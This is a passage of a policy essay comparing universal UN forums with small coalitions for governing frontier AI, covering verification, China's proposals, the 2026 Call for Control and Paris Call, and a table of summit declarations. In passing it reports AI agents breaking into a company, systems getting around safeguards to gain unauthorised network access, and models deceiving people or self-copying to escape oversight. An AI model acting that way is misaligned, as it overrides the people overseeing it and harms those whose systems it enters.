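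Universal membership does not guarantee legitimacy on this standard either. One cited example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. An AI forum of all 193 UN member states would likewise have a poor claim to govern if it never made anyone safer.

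### Obedience and coverage

The practical argument for universal forums rests more on the need for verification than on fairness. Ryan writes that a system for managing serious risks has to check that people do what they promised, and that inspectors have to look where the danger is rather than where governments already trust one another. A coalition that audits every frontier developer in its member countries could still miss a company that trains a model in a rented data centre abroad, or a terrorist who runs a downloaded model in a country whose police share no evidence with the members.

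The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. This reasoning explains why a shallow agreement among all five imaginary states gave more protection against a pandemic than the best club did.

How many countries a forum should include depends on the danger it addresses. Very few countries can train a frontier model, but once one is available for download, far more people can misuse it, and they could be almost anywhere. Near-universal membership therefore makes more sense for police cooperation than for limits on training. The World Internet Conference, for example, has proposed standard procedures for investigating AI abuse across borders and preserving electronic evidence.

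The claim that states obey rules they helped to write has less support. Ryan asserts it without evidence. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that moral support for an institution may survive a change in a state's interests, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Their account of the WTO is evidence against the claim, since poor countries had little real choice about the trade rules agreed between 1986 and 1994 but accepted them because the alternatives were worse. An AI club that controlled access to chips might get the same grudging acceptance.

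However, grudging acceptance may work less well for AI than for trade. An exporter notices when a foreign port charges an illegal tariff, and complains. If a government ignores a company's secret training run, there may be nobody able to notice. Safety rules would then rely more on officials who want them to work, and such officials are easier to find in countries that helped write the rules.

Ryan's model is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, both of which were meant for rivals as well as friends. He also gives a counterexample that Amodei does not use. In 2001, after ten years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early because it will be difficult. The United States could likewise reject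 any AI agreement that needs its consent, including one made by a small club to which it belongs.

Ryan proposes four steps. The General Assembly would open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Designers of the verification system would draw on arms control, where inspectors have had to work between governments that distrust each other. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Ryan does not ask democracies to stop coordinating in the meantime, but he calls their coordination "only the beginning".

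### Who decides what counts as safe

A group that writes safety tests also decides which dangers to look for. It might test whether a foreign spy could steal a model, or whether the model refuses a dangerous request in Swahili as reliably as in English. Both matter, but AI companies and their governments have commercial and military reasons to test for the first that they lack for the second. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, makes the general point that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe and trustworthy.

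Schoemaker gives two examples of producer-led arrangements. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would vet frontier models before they entered the American market. AI companies would fund it, and it would answer to Washington. Its model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The second is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that has worked since December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, computing power and critical minerals. It admits countries according to their geopolitical alignment. Schoemaker argues that for a country without a frontier developer, choosing among such arrangements amounts to choosing a patron.

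On this view, the problem with Pax Silica is its entry rule, which a group of any size could adopt. Political scientists often define multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) also uses this definition, under which a group of only three states could be multilateral. A small club that admitted any country meeting a published safety standard would avoid much of Schoemaker's complaint, though its founders would still have written the standard.

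The World Internet Conference also objects that advanced countries set standards early, leaving latecomers to pay to meet requirements they did not shape. It accuses some governments of using export controls to seek strategic advantage under the guise of controlling technology. A government that bans chip exports may sincerely fear what an adversary would do with advanced AI and also welcome the lead the ban gives its own companies, so outsiders have good reason to want an independent assessment of the danger.

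Producers cannot simply be left out, because they know the models best, and the UN does work with them. In July 2026 it launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. According to Stokel-Walker, academics and civil society groups had no seats, and an open letter objected. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but it cannot make rules.

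Producers are also active in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the ITU's effort to build a common system for evaluating AI models. Arnaud Taddei of the American chipmaker Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas the Chinese have planned and organised. Universal membership gives every country the right to object to a biased test, but a ministry with two technical staff may not spot the bias. Helping such ministries to spot it is one way capacity-building can serve safety.

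### "Small cliques" and China's plans

The phrase "small cliques" comes from the same November 2025 report by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The report objects to exclusive standards and rules made by such groups. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge jointly led the programme behind it. Earlier that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued for starting a safety process with Britain and the United States. His position is compatible with the report's if the small process is a first step, although the report also criticises bilateral agreements for weakening international rules.

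The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference's own staff. The broader list of experts and contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, as well as academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, some of whom may only have commented on a draft. Several of the Chinese companies stand to gain from looser export controls, much as Anthropic stands to gain from tighter ones.

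The report proposes a global platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would set standards, coordinate the UN's existing work on AI and have some power to oversee governments. Conventions would gradually turn voluntary commitments into obligations, with heavier duties for countries that have more advanced technology. Experts would discuss routine risks, while the gravest would go to senior officials or heads of government. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend dangerous research, halt the release of a model or freeze funding.

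These emergency powers would give the platform more depth than any AI agreement now in force. The report does not settle who would order a halt or what would happen if the government concerned refused. It acknowledges that international negotiations usually take years, while AI models change within months or even weeks. Governments would have to agree on the emergency procedure well before they needed it.

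China's official position is broadly similar. The government set it out in a Global AI Governance Initiative and, in July 2025, a Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to the World Internet Conference, China's policy documents call for balancing development with safety and include guidelines for trustworthy AI that address loss of control. The Foreign Ministry wants the UN to have the central role. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, industry minister Li Lecheng spoke of "openness and inclusiveness" and of building a global industrial ecosystem together.

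China also proposed an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping unveiled it in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with Guterres beside him. Schoemaker describes it as China-led and explicitly aimed at the global South, and counts it as a competitor to the UN's approach. Open membership alone does not make a body universal. If China wrote the rules and chose the work programme, other members would be in much the same position as latecomers to Amodei's coalition.

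Beijing's support for inclusive governance is weak evidence that it would accept a strong universal agreement on safety. Supporting equal access to AI requires little of China and may win it friends among developing countries, while letting a UN body inspect a Chinese developer or stop a training run would be a much larger concession.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN forum that now exists is much more modest than Ryan's or the World Internet Conference's proposals. Governments promised a dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created it by consensus in resolution 79/325, which also set up the UN's scientific panel on AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, describes the dialogue as the first universal forum with a General Assembly mandate to deliberate on AI governance. The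 UN says the dialogue's purpose is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The mandate covers civilian AI, although Guterres warned in Geneva that the same models and chips were already in use on the battlefield, according to Donmez (2026).

El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, including diplomats, company staff, academics and campaigners. Participants had sent in over 1,500 written submissions. Participation was much broader than in initiatives from which 118 states had been absent.

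Governments exchanged views at the session but did not agree on a treaty or any binding rules. An EJIL: Talk! post found little common ground in their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights at all. Many participants called for some coordination of rules, but they said very little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to AI for all countries and help in governing it, an area where commitments were possible, according to the post.

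A meeting like this gives a small country a place to question the United States and China without first joining either side, which Schoemaker considers the UN's main advantage. Governments can also compare their rules and find out where they conflict. But a discussion leaves developers free to act as before, so the first session will change what they do only if governments later act on what they heard. The governments will meet again in New York in May 2027.

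### Agreement among 193 states

At the ITU's AI for Good summit, held in Geneva the same week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the global South real power over AI's rules. She replied that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker reported that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

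After the opening of the Global Dialogue, Baerbock urged governments and technology companies to protect children from AI without waiting for all 193 states to agree on a framework. She said countries acting together could shape the rules first, as coalitions from several regions had done on climate change and human rights. Donmez also quotes the co-chair Egriselda López, who defended the universal platform, saying it "can make a difference". Their views are compatible because a coalition can act first and bring its proposals to the UN later.

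Defenders of universal forums also reply that a forum can set norms without a treaty, most clearly through technical standards. An agency such as the ITU agrees on a voluntary method for testing models. A ministry can then decide to buy only models that have passed the test, or a regulator can write it into national law. Companies that want to sell there then have a reason to comply, even if their own governments never signed anything. Bilel Jamoussi, an ITU standards official, called this the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models in March 2025, and its supporters are now turning it into a testing system.

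Standards can spread good methods this way, but they have less influence on a developer that doesn't need the market where they apply. A shared way of scoring models also doesn't require anyone to test whether a model could help with biological weapons. Someone must first propose that test, and governments with different interests must then accept it. Natorski finds that even in forums where companies and campaigners take part, states keep the decisive role in negotiating voluntary commitments and carrying them out.

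Voluntary norms may run into some of the disagreements that block a treaty, though a government risks less by accepting norms than by signing a treaty. Even a text that every member of a forum adopts can fail to cover much of the AI industry, as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics did.

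## The case for small groups that open to others, and the case that neither will work

Naím and Amodei both expected their small groups to admit more countries later, and Baerbock wanted willing governments to act before all 193 agreed. Such a group could start with a club's firm rules and eventually include nearly every country, but it might weaken those rules when reluctant countries join.

### Starting with the keenest states

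George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that a group that starts with its most cooperative members and admits others gradually can end up with deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the start. The eleven states in the model that Gilligan described, ranked from keenest to most reluctant, can illustrate this if we assume instead that changing their common rule takes two-thirds of the votes. Each state votes to tighten the rule when it is looser than the state prefers, and to loosen it when it is stricter.

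If all eleven states begin together with no rule, they need eight votes to tighten it. The eighth-keenest state sets the limit, because only seven states want a stricter rule than it does. If the five keenest begin alone, they need four votes, so the fourth-keenest state sets the limit. The other six then join one at a time. Once all eleven are members, loosening the rule takes eight votes, but only the seven least keen states want it looser, so the rule stays where the fourth-keenest state wanted it.

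The head start lasts only because the rule is hard to change. If a simple majority were enough, six of the eleven states could loosen it to the level the sixth state prefers, which is also the level all eleven would have chosen if they had founded the club together. A club that plans to grow must therefore make its founding rules hard to amend, or admit each candidate only once it wants roughly the existing rules.

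The reluctant states must also have a reason to join. In the earlier example of five imaginary states, A, B and C could agree on an obligation of 6, while D would accept only 3. D will join later only if membership offers a benefit worth the extra burden, such as access to chips. If D joins, the agreement covers 95 per cent of capability at a depth of 6 and scores 5.7, twice the 2.85 that the four would have reached by negotiating together from the start. Even if D never joins, the founders' agreement scores higher than 2.85.

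Waiting for others to join is more dangerous when safety depends on the least careful state, as it may with an engineered pandemic. On that assumption, a shallow agreement among all five states scores 1 immediately, while the founders' club scores 0 until both D and E have joined, and then 6. Starting small is the better choice only if D and E join before a developer in either state builds a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Expansion could take too long. The six countries that founded the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in 1957 admitted no new members until 1973.

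Britain was among the countries that joined that year, and it had to accept a farm policy the founders had designed for themselves. Because of that policy, British governments complained for years that they paid too much, and in 1984 they won a permanent rebate. The farm policy survived Britain's entry, as advocates of starting small would predict, but the other members had to fund the rebate.

A latecomer to an AI club might have less reason to accept such rules. Britain wanted to trade with its neighbours and had no comparable market elsewhere, whereas China has its own AI developers and has already launched its own organisation. An AI club could consult likely members while drafting its rules, which would take little beyond the founders' time. It could also promise to review the rules whenever a major country joined, but a review would reopen negotiations and might weaken the deeper commitments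 that starting small had made possible.

### Dividing the work between small and large bodies

Robyn Eckersley tried to answer the latecomers' complaint by proposing a climate council that would give them seats from the start, though Falkner doubted it could work. In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (2012), she objected to "exclusive minilateralism", in which the major powers negotiate among themselves, as unjust and likely to serve those powers' interests.

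Eckersley's alternative, inclusive minilateralism, rests on a principle she called common but differentiated representation. She adapted it from a rule in the UN climate convention, under which all countries share responsibility for the climate but rich countries carry more of it. In her version, all countries would be represented, but only some would take part in the negotiations directly. One island state, for example, might speak for others threatened by rising seas.

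For AI, the most capable countries and the most responsible ones are largely the same, because the danger begins with whoever builds the models. The United States and China would take most of the seats for both, so the group could be smaller than a climate council. Finding representatives for the most vulnerable countries would be harder, because an engineered pathogen could reach any country, whereas scientists can predict which islands will flood. Countries with weak hospitals could be chosen, but a health ministry with too few doctors may also have nobody who can judge a safety test. Its government might drop its objections if a larger power offered it a data centre.

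In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), David Victor and Robert Keohane, who helped to write the standard of legitimacy described earlier, suggested that governments should stop looking for a single forum. Governments had built a loosely connected set of climate institutions instead of an integrated system of rules, because their interests differed and they were unsure what others would do. Keohane and Victor expected this arrangement to last. They argued that, if well run, it could do better than any comprehensive system governments would realistically accept, because countries could move at different speeds and change course as they learned more. But they saw little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to meet the goals under discussion.

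The Carnegie Endowment applied the idea to AI in 2024. It identified four jobs for international bodies: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Some of this work needs every country, while some may be possible only in a small group. Companies might also need formal membership in certain bodies. A government could use both the UN and a club, each for the work that suited it.

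Such a division of labour might protect catastrophic-risk priorities by giving them their own body, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted. But with nobody in charge of the whole, each body can assume that another is handling the hardest problem. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, participants said little about which forum should deal with threats to peace and security. Carnegie warns that such gaps also make it harder to hold governments to account. It recommends that countries first agree on shared principles, and cites cyberspace as a warning of how far cooperation can fragment when the major powers disagree. AI looks more like cyberspace than climate because of relations between the United States and China.

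### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes an open club with both an entry test and a reason to join. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies or individual models. To pass, a country would have to show that it supervised its developers to an agreed international standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

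The design borrows from civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering, where international bodies already set standards for national regulators. But the import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can inspect a car for faulty brakes but cannot easily tell whether its designers used an AI model from an uncertified country.

The agreed standard would also need to specify which models a country must supervise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals that set the line by the amount of computation used in training. Trager and colleagues put it at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while others suggest figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at the top of that range. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so dangerous models would increasingly fall below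 any fixed line.

Certifying countries still leaves each national regulator to judge which models its developers may release. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. They nevertheless propose a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause the development of a model, which is far more authority than the existing network has.

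### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, the 22 leaders behind it include those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Kazakhstan, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also joined. The group is closer to Eckersley's table than a club of rich democracies would be, but it lacks the two most capable countries.

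The signatories want developers to publish how they manage safety, to test every advanced model before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to find the risks. They urge governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trustworthy testing, so that the gap does not widen between those that benefit from AI and those that don't.

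Their most ambitious request is for UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when a model crossed a defined threshold of capability. A small coalition would thus hand the work over to a universal body, as Eckersley's council was meant to do with its climate deals.

The leaders did not specify the thresholds or say what governments would have to do after meeting. Writing a report could also be enough to meet the commitment to "explore". The Call therefore differs from the clubs Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had in mind, whose founders first bind themselves to strict rules and then offer those rules to others. Its signatories mostly say what companies and the UN should do. Later signatories would have little to accept, so the Call is easy to join but has almost no depth of its own.

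### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video. He wrote afterwards that "we secured commitments from everyone", in NDTV's (2026) translation, but not everyone signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories on the day.

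Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that signed were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. OpenAI signed alongside the company that its agents had broken into in July. The civil society signatories were LawZero (led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part but are not on the Canadian list, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early endorser. ABC Color reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended without signing. The UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sent representatives, but Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants. China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to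 BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The text gives developers and governments different tasks, along with some that they share.

| Party | What it undertook |
|---|---|
| Developers | Tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks; let qualified independent experts evaluate them; build ways to interrupt a model; strengthen internal oversight |
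| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders; plan confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Both | Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository; improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents; study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation |

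Some of these undertakings would change very little. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which adds no obligation for a developer whose government has no such standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted outside auditors or evaluators in September, under the White House Accord. The promises on shutdown mechanisms and published results go beyond what the accord is known to require. The repository will probably contain the least information about biological weapons, because much of what tests reveal about them is sensitive.

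The published versions differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the priorities that need immediate results, while the Canadian government's version omits the word. The omission may be only a drafting slip, but verification is the undertaking that governments and companies would find hardest to accept.

The Paris Call reaches beyond its six states. The American government stayed out, but several American companies signed, including two leading frontier developers. A club that admits companies can therefore include those whose government is reluctant to join, at least until that government objects.

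*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the text for lacking enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but did not think it would work without regulators to follow up.

Britain has the most definite plan for taking the matter further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), and Libnanews reports that he wants to use the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The G20 consists of the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries, including the United States and China. It comes close to the group of about 20 that Naím recommended for climate change. But it works by consensus, so the United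 States or China could water down or block a text on AI.

Governments are also following up in pairs. Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership in October, with plans to share sensitive reports through intelligence channels, compare methods for evaluating models and possibly exchange staff. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, evidently did not think the two declarations he had signed were enough. On 18 November he was still warning that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

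### The case for preparing to react

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that most of this effort is misplaced. Writing before either declaration existed, he criticizes any attempt to set up meaningful international rules before powerful AI systems arrive. He thinks no design for such rules could give every country what it wants, because no large AI power has a good reason to propose terms that the others could accept. In his view, advocates of these rules wrongly treat the problem as one of coordination.

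Leicht thinks most agreements would be "a farce" without the United States. If Washington wanted to restrain its developers, it could do so on its own. It may want other countries to host its bases or restrict exports to China, but it does not want them to regulate AI more. A Chinese proposal would fare no better, because any country that supported it would risk losing access to American chips and models.

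Leicht argues that middle powers have too little leverage to force a decision, and that both great powers may suspect them of using safety to catch up. The plan for "bridge powers" to build their own frontier models would invite that suspicion.

Checking compliance would make things worse, because inspectors might need information that both governments increasingly regard as strategic, such as a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or how much computing power the training used. Leicht grants that verification is becoming technically possible, but he thinks neither side will trust it. He compares the problem to disarmament rather than to earlier agreements on civilian technology, which did not require countries to reveal secrets.

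Leicht also doubts that a bargain would survive the years it takes to negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products. Once AI became important to voters and the economy, national leaders reopened compromises that their officials had already settled, and the law almost failed. A club that hopes to grow slowly has the same problem. The earlier eleven-state example assumed that each state's preferences stay fixed, but Leicht expects governments to change their minds repeatedly as they discover what AI can do, so a founding member could become the most reluctant one.

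Leicht would therefore focus on preparing to react. He expects governments to cooperate after something has gone wrong, such as a cyberattack or a costly arms race, and to agree on narrow measures in a hurry. He wants experts to have short, separable proposals ready for a crisis meeting, and to explain AI to middle powers that might mediate. His examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships after years of expensive competition, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. A handful of powers negotiated each agreement, including the rivals whose behaviour mattered most. Leicht's examples are therefore stronger evidence against acting early than against acting in small groups.

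The 2026 declarations weaken his premise that middle powers cared less about AI than the governments they hoped to restrain. That is hard to say of 22 leaders who signed a text about controlling frontier models, though signing it does not prove that they understand the technology or would sacrifice much to make it safer. American developers also signed the Paris Call, which shows that an initiative can involve frontier developers without the US government's consent.

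On balance, the two texts support his central claim. The United States and China signed neither, and no signatory agreed to let foreign inspectors examine a model. Even the talks between Washington and Beijing fit his prediction that the United States would prefer bilateral deals. Evidence against his claim would have to show a great power accepting a burdensome check that it would otherwise have refused, and neither text contains such a case.

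The timing is more ambiguous. The leaders behind the Call for Control cited systems that had already got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real networks, which suggests they were reacting, as Leicht expected. But those incidents were small, and the leaders hoped to prevent much larger ones. If any agreement that follows a warning counts as reactive, Leicht's prediction becomes almost impossible to disprove, because governments seldom regulate a danger before they see signs of it.

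His advice is also riskier for some dangers than for others. Governments could repair the damage from a large cyberattack and make rules to prevent the next one, but if an engineered pathogen were released, even a well-prepared treaty would come too late for many of the people it was meant to protect. Preparation could still help after a smaller accident, and existing groups have already begun or promised some of it. Officials at a crisis meeting would need comparable test results and a trusted way to report incidents, and they would have little time to develop either.

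## Does wider membership push catastrophic risk off the agenda?

People who want to start with a small group usually assume that a larger one would write a weaker text. Between 2023 and 2026, groups ranging from seven countries to 193 agreed on texts about AI, and comparing those texts is one way to check that assumption.

A subject can drop out of an agreement because negotiators weaken the wording on it or crowd it out with other subjects. Both problems should get worse as a group grows, so limiting membership is a sensible remedy for them. But a subject can also drop out because a leading state changes its mind and stops asking for it. Limiting membership doesn't prevent that, and it may make the damage worse, because few other members of a small group have enough influence to keep the subject on the agenda.

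### What governments agreed

Nine non-binding texts are worth comparing, and four of them come from the AI summits. The oldest of the four is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), followed by the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris summit closed in February 2025 with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The New Delhi summit ended a year later with a declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of the countries endorsing it.

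The UN General Assembly adopted two more texts in 2024, the Global Digital Compact and resolution 78/265, which began as the draft *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The last three come from the G7: the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers, a leaders' statement on AI and prosperity from Kananaskis in Canada, and the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026) from Evian in France.

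| Text | Parties | Catastrophic risks named | Specific duty | Follow-up | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Misuse in biotechnology and cybersecurity; loss of control | None beyond building shared evidence and national policies | Another summit in 2024 | Human rights, bias, privacy, development |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk | Proposals due before the Paris summit | Innovation, copyright, energy use, education |
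| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | None on frontier AI | Later summits and conferences | Access, competition, jobs, energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | None | General promise of cooperation | Access, growth, science, skills, energy |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | All 193 UN members, without a vote | None; mentions accidents and malicious actors | None; encourages testing before release | Continued work by UN agencies | Sustainable development, human rights, data, jobs |
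| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | All 193 UN members, without a vote | None | Set up a scientific panel and a dialogue | Review in 2027 | Internet access, digital economy, online safety, data |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seven countries and the EU | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; self-copying models | Asks developers to test models and publish reports on them | Reporting scheme run by the OECD from 2025 | Labelling AI content, data protection, research on climate and health |
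| G7 Kananaskis, June 2025 | Seven countries and the EU | None | None on frontier risk | Network to spread AI in government | Growth, small businesses, energy |
| G7 Evian growth statement, June 2026 | Seven countries and the EU | Frontier models, as a risk to financial stability | Finance ministers and central banks to assess the effects | The assessment itself | Trade imbalances, lending, economic policy |

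Groups of seven to 28 countries wrote the three texts that name biological dangers and loss of control, and no larger group named either. This pattern is consistent with wider membership pushing catastrophic risk aside, but it may also reflect timing. All three texts date from between October 2023 and May 2024, and in later texts the G7 was hardly more specific than the larger groups, apart from its request at Evian for a study of frontier models.

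Resolution 78/265 and the Kananaskis statement help separate the effect of membership size from that of timing. The resolution came early and had a very wide membership, while the Kananaskis statement came later and had a narrow one, yet both omit biological weapons and loss of control. Wide membership may therefore have kept these risks out of the resolution even while leading governments cared about them, but the later statement omitted them despite its narrow membership. The Call for Control and the Paris Call, neither of which the US government joined, included them again in the autumn of 2026.

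Naming a risk also requires little of a government. The countries at Bletchley named several risks but accepted no duty that a government could clearly breach.

### Four summits

From the start, governments addressed catastrophic risk alongside a broader set of issues. In the Bletchley Declaration, countries including China and the United States agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Earlier in the document, they described bias, privacy, fairness and human rights as critically important. They also welcomed help for developing countries that wanted to build up their AI skills.

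Six months later in Seoul, ministers added sections on innovation and inclusivity, covering copyright, small businesses, low-power chips and digital literacy. The safety section still became more precise, which suggests that added subjects don't always crowd out catastrophic risk. The ministers said a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. However, they left out large cyberattacks, one of the main concerns at Bletchley.

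Membership hardly changed between the two meetings. Brazil, China and Ireland were missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. China's absence may have made precise language easier to agree on. But India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part, so governments with urgent development needs will endorse a paragraph about biological weapons.

A smaller group at the same summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, had agreed a declaration the day before (UK government, 2024). It discussed safety, innovation and inclusivity in general terms, whereas the ministers, from almost three times as many countries, spelled out the dangers. This is only weak evidence against small groups, because leaders' declarations are often short and general.

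Computer Weekly reported that the ministers' countries had also committed to developing shared thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards. In their own, looser wording, the ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies and academics, "with the ambition" of having proposals to consider before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and devoted most of the text to access, competition, jobs and energy.

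The group had roughly doubled by then. Business Standard counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, though other counts put the total at 61. The newspaper also reported that the statement called for urgent action on inequality and for capacity-building in developing countries.

The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so Britain objected at least partly because the text was too thin. The US vice-president, JD Vance, whose government had taken office three weeks earlier, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Paris summit combined a new host, a new American government and twice as many countries, so it is poor evidence of the effect of any one of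 them.

By the New Delhi summit, catastrophic risk had almost disappeared from the agenda. The signatories wrote that it remained important to understand the "potential security aspects" of AI, and recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures. They attached the word "voluntary" to nearly every initiative in the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, initially adopted the declaration. Many people had hoped the summit would show middle powers how to shape AI, and some left disappointed.

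In the Seoul statement, ministers from 27 countries described how a model might help a terrorist. Less than two years later, all of those countries except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left this out.

The available draft doesn't support the idea that the other 65 countries negotiated catastrophic risk out of the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised version that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, nine days before the declaration's date. Its security paragraph matches the final one word for word, and it has only the letters A, B and C where the endorsing countries would later appear. Negotiators could have weakened the paragraph in an earlier version, but nobody did so in the last days before the summit.

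Countries also kept joining once the text was final. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) names Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as late arrivals. These countries can't have weakened the text by joining. So many countries may have joined because the declaration committed them to so little. India might also have chosen weak wording to attract more signatories. The prospect of wide membership would then have diluted the text without any bargaining, and a draft from the final week would not show this.

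Attention to catastrophic risk fell over the summit series as the number of signatories rose, but this doesn't show that the additional signatories caused the fall, because each host also chose the theme. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit", and the texts changed much as those titles suggest.

### Seven members throughout

The G7 had the same seven member countries in 2026 as in 2023, so new members cannot explain any change in its attention to frontier risk.

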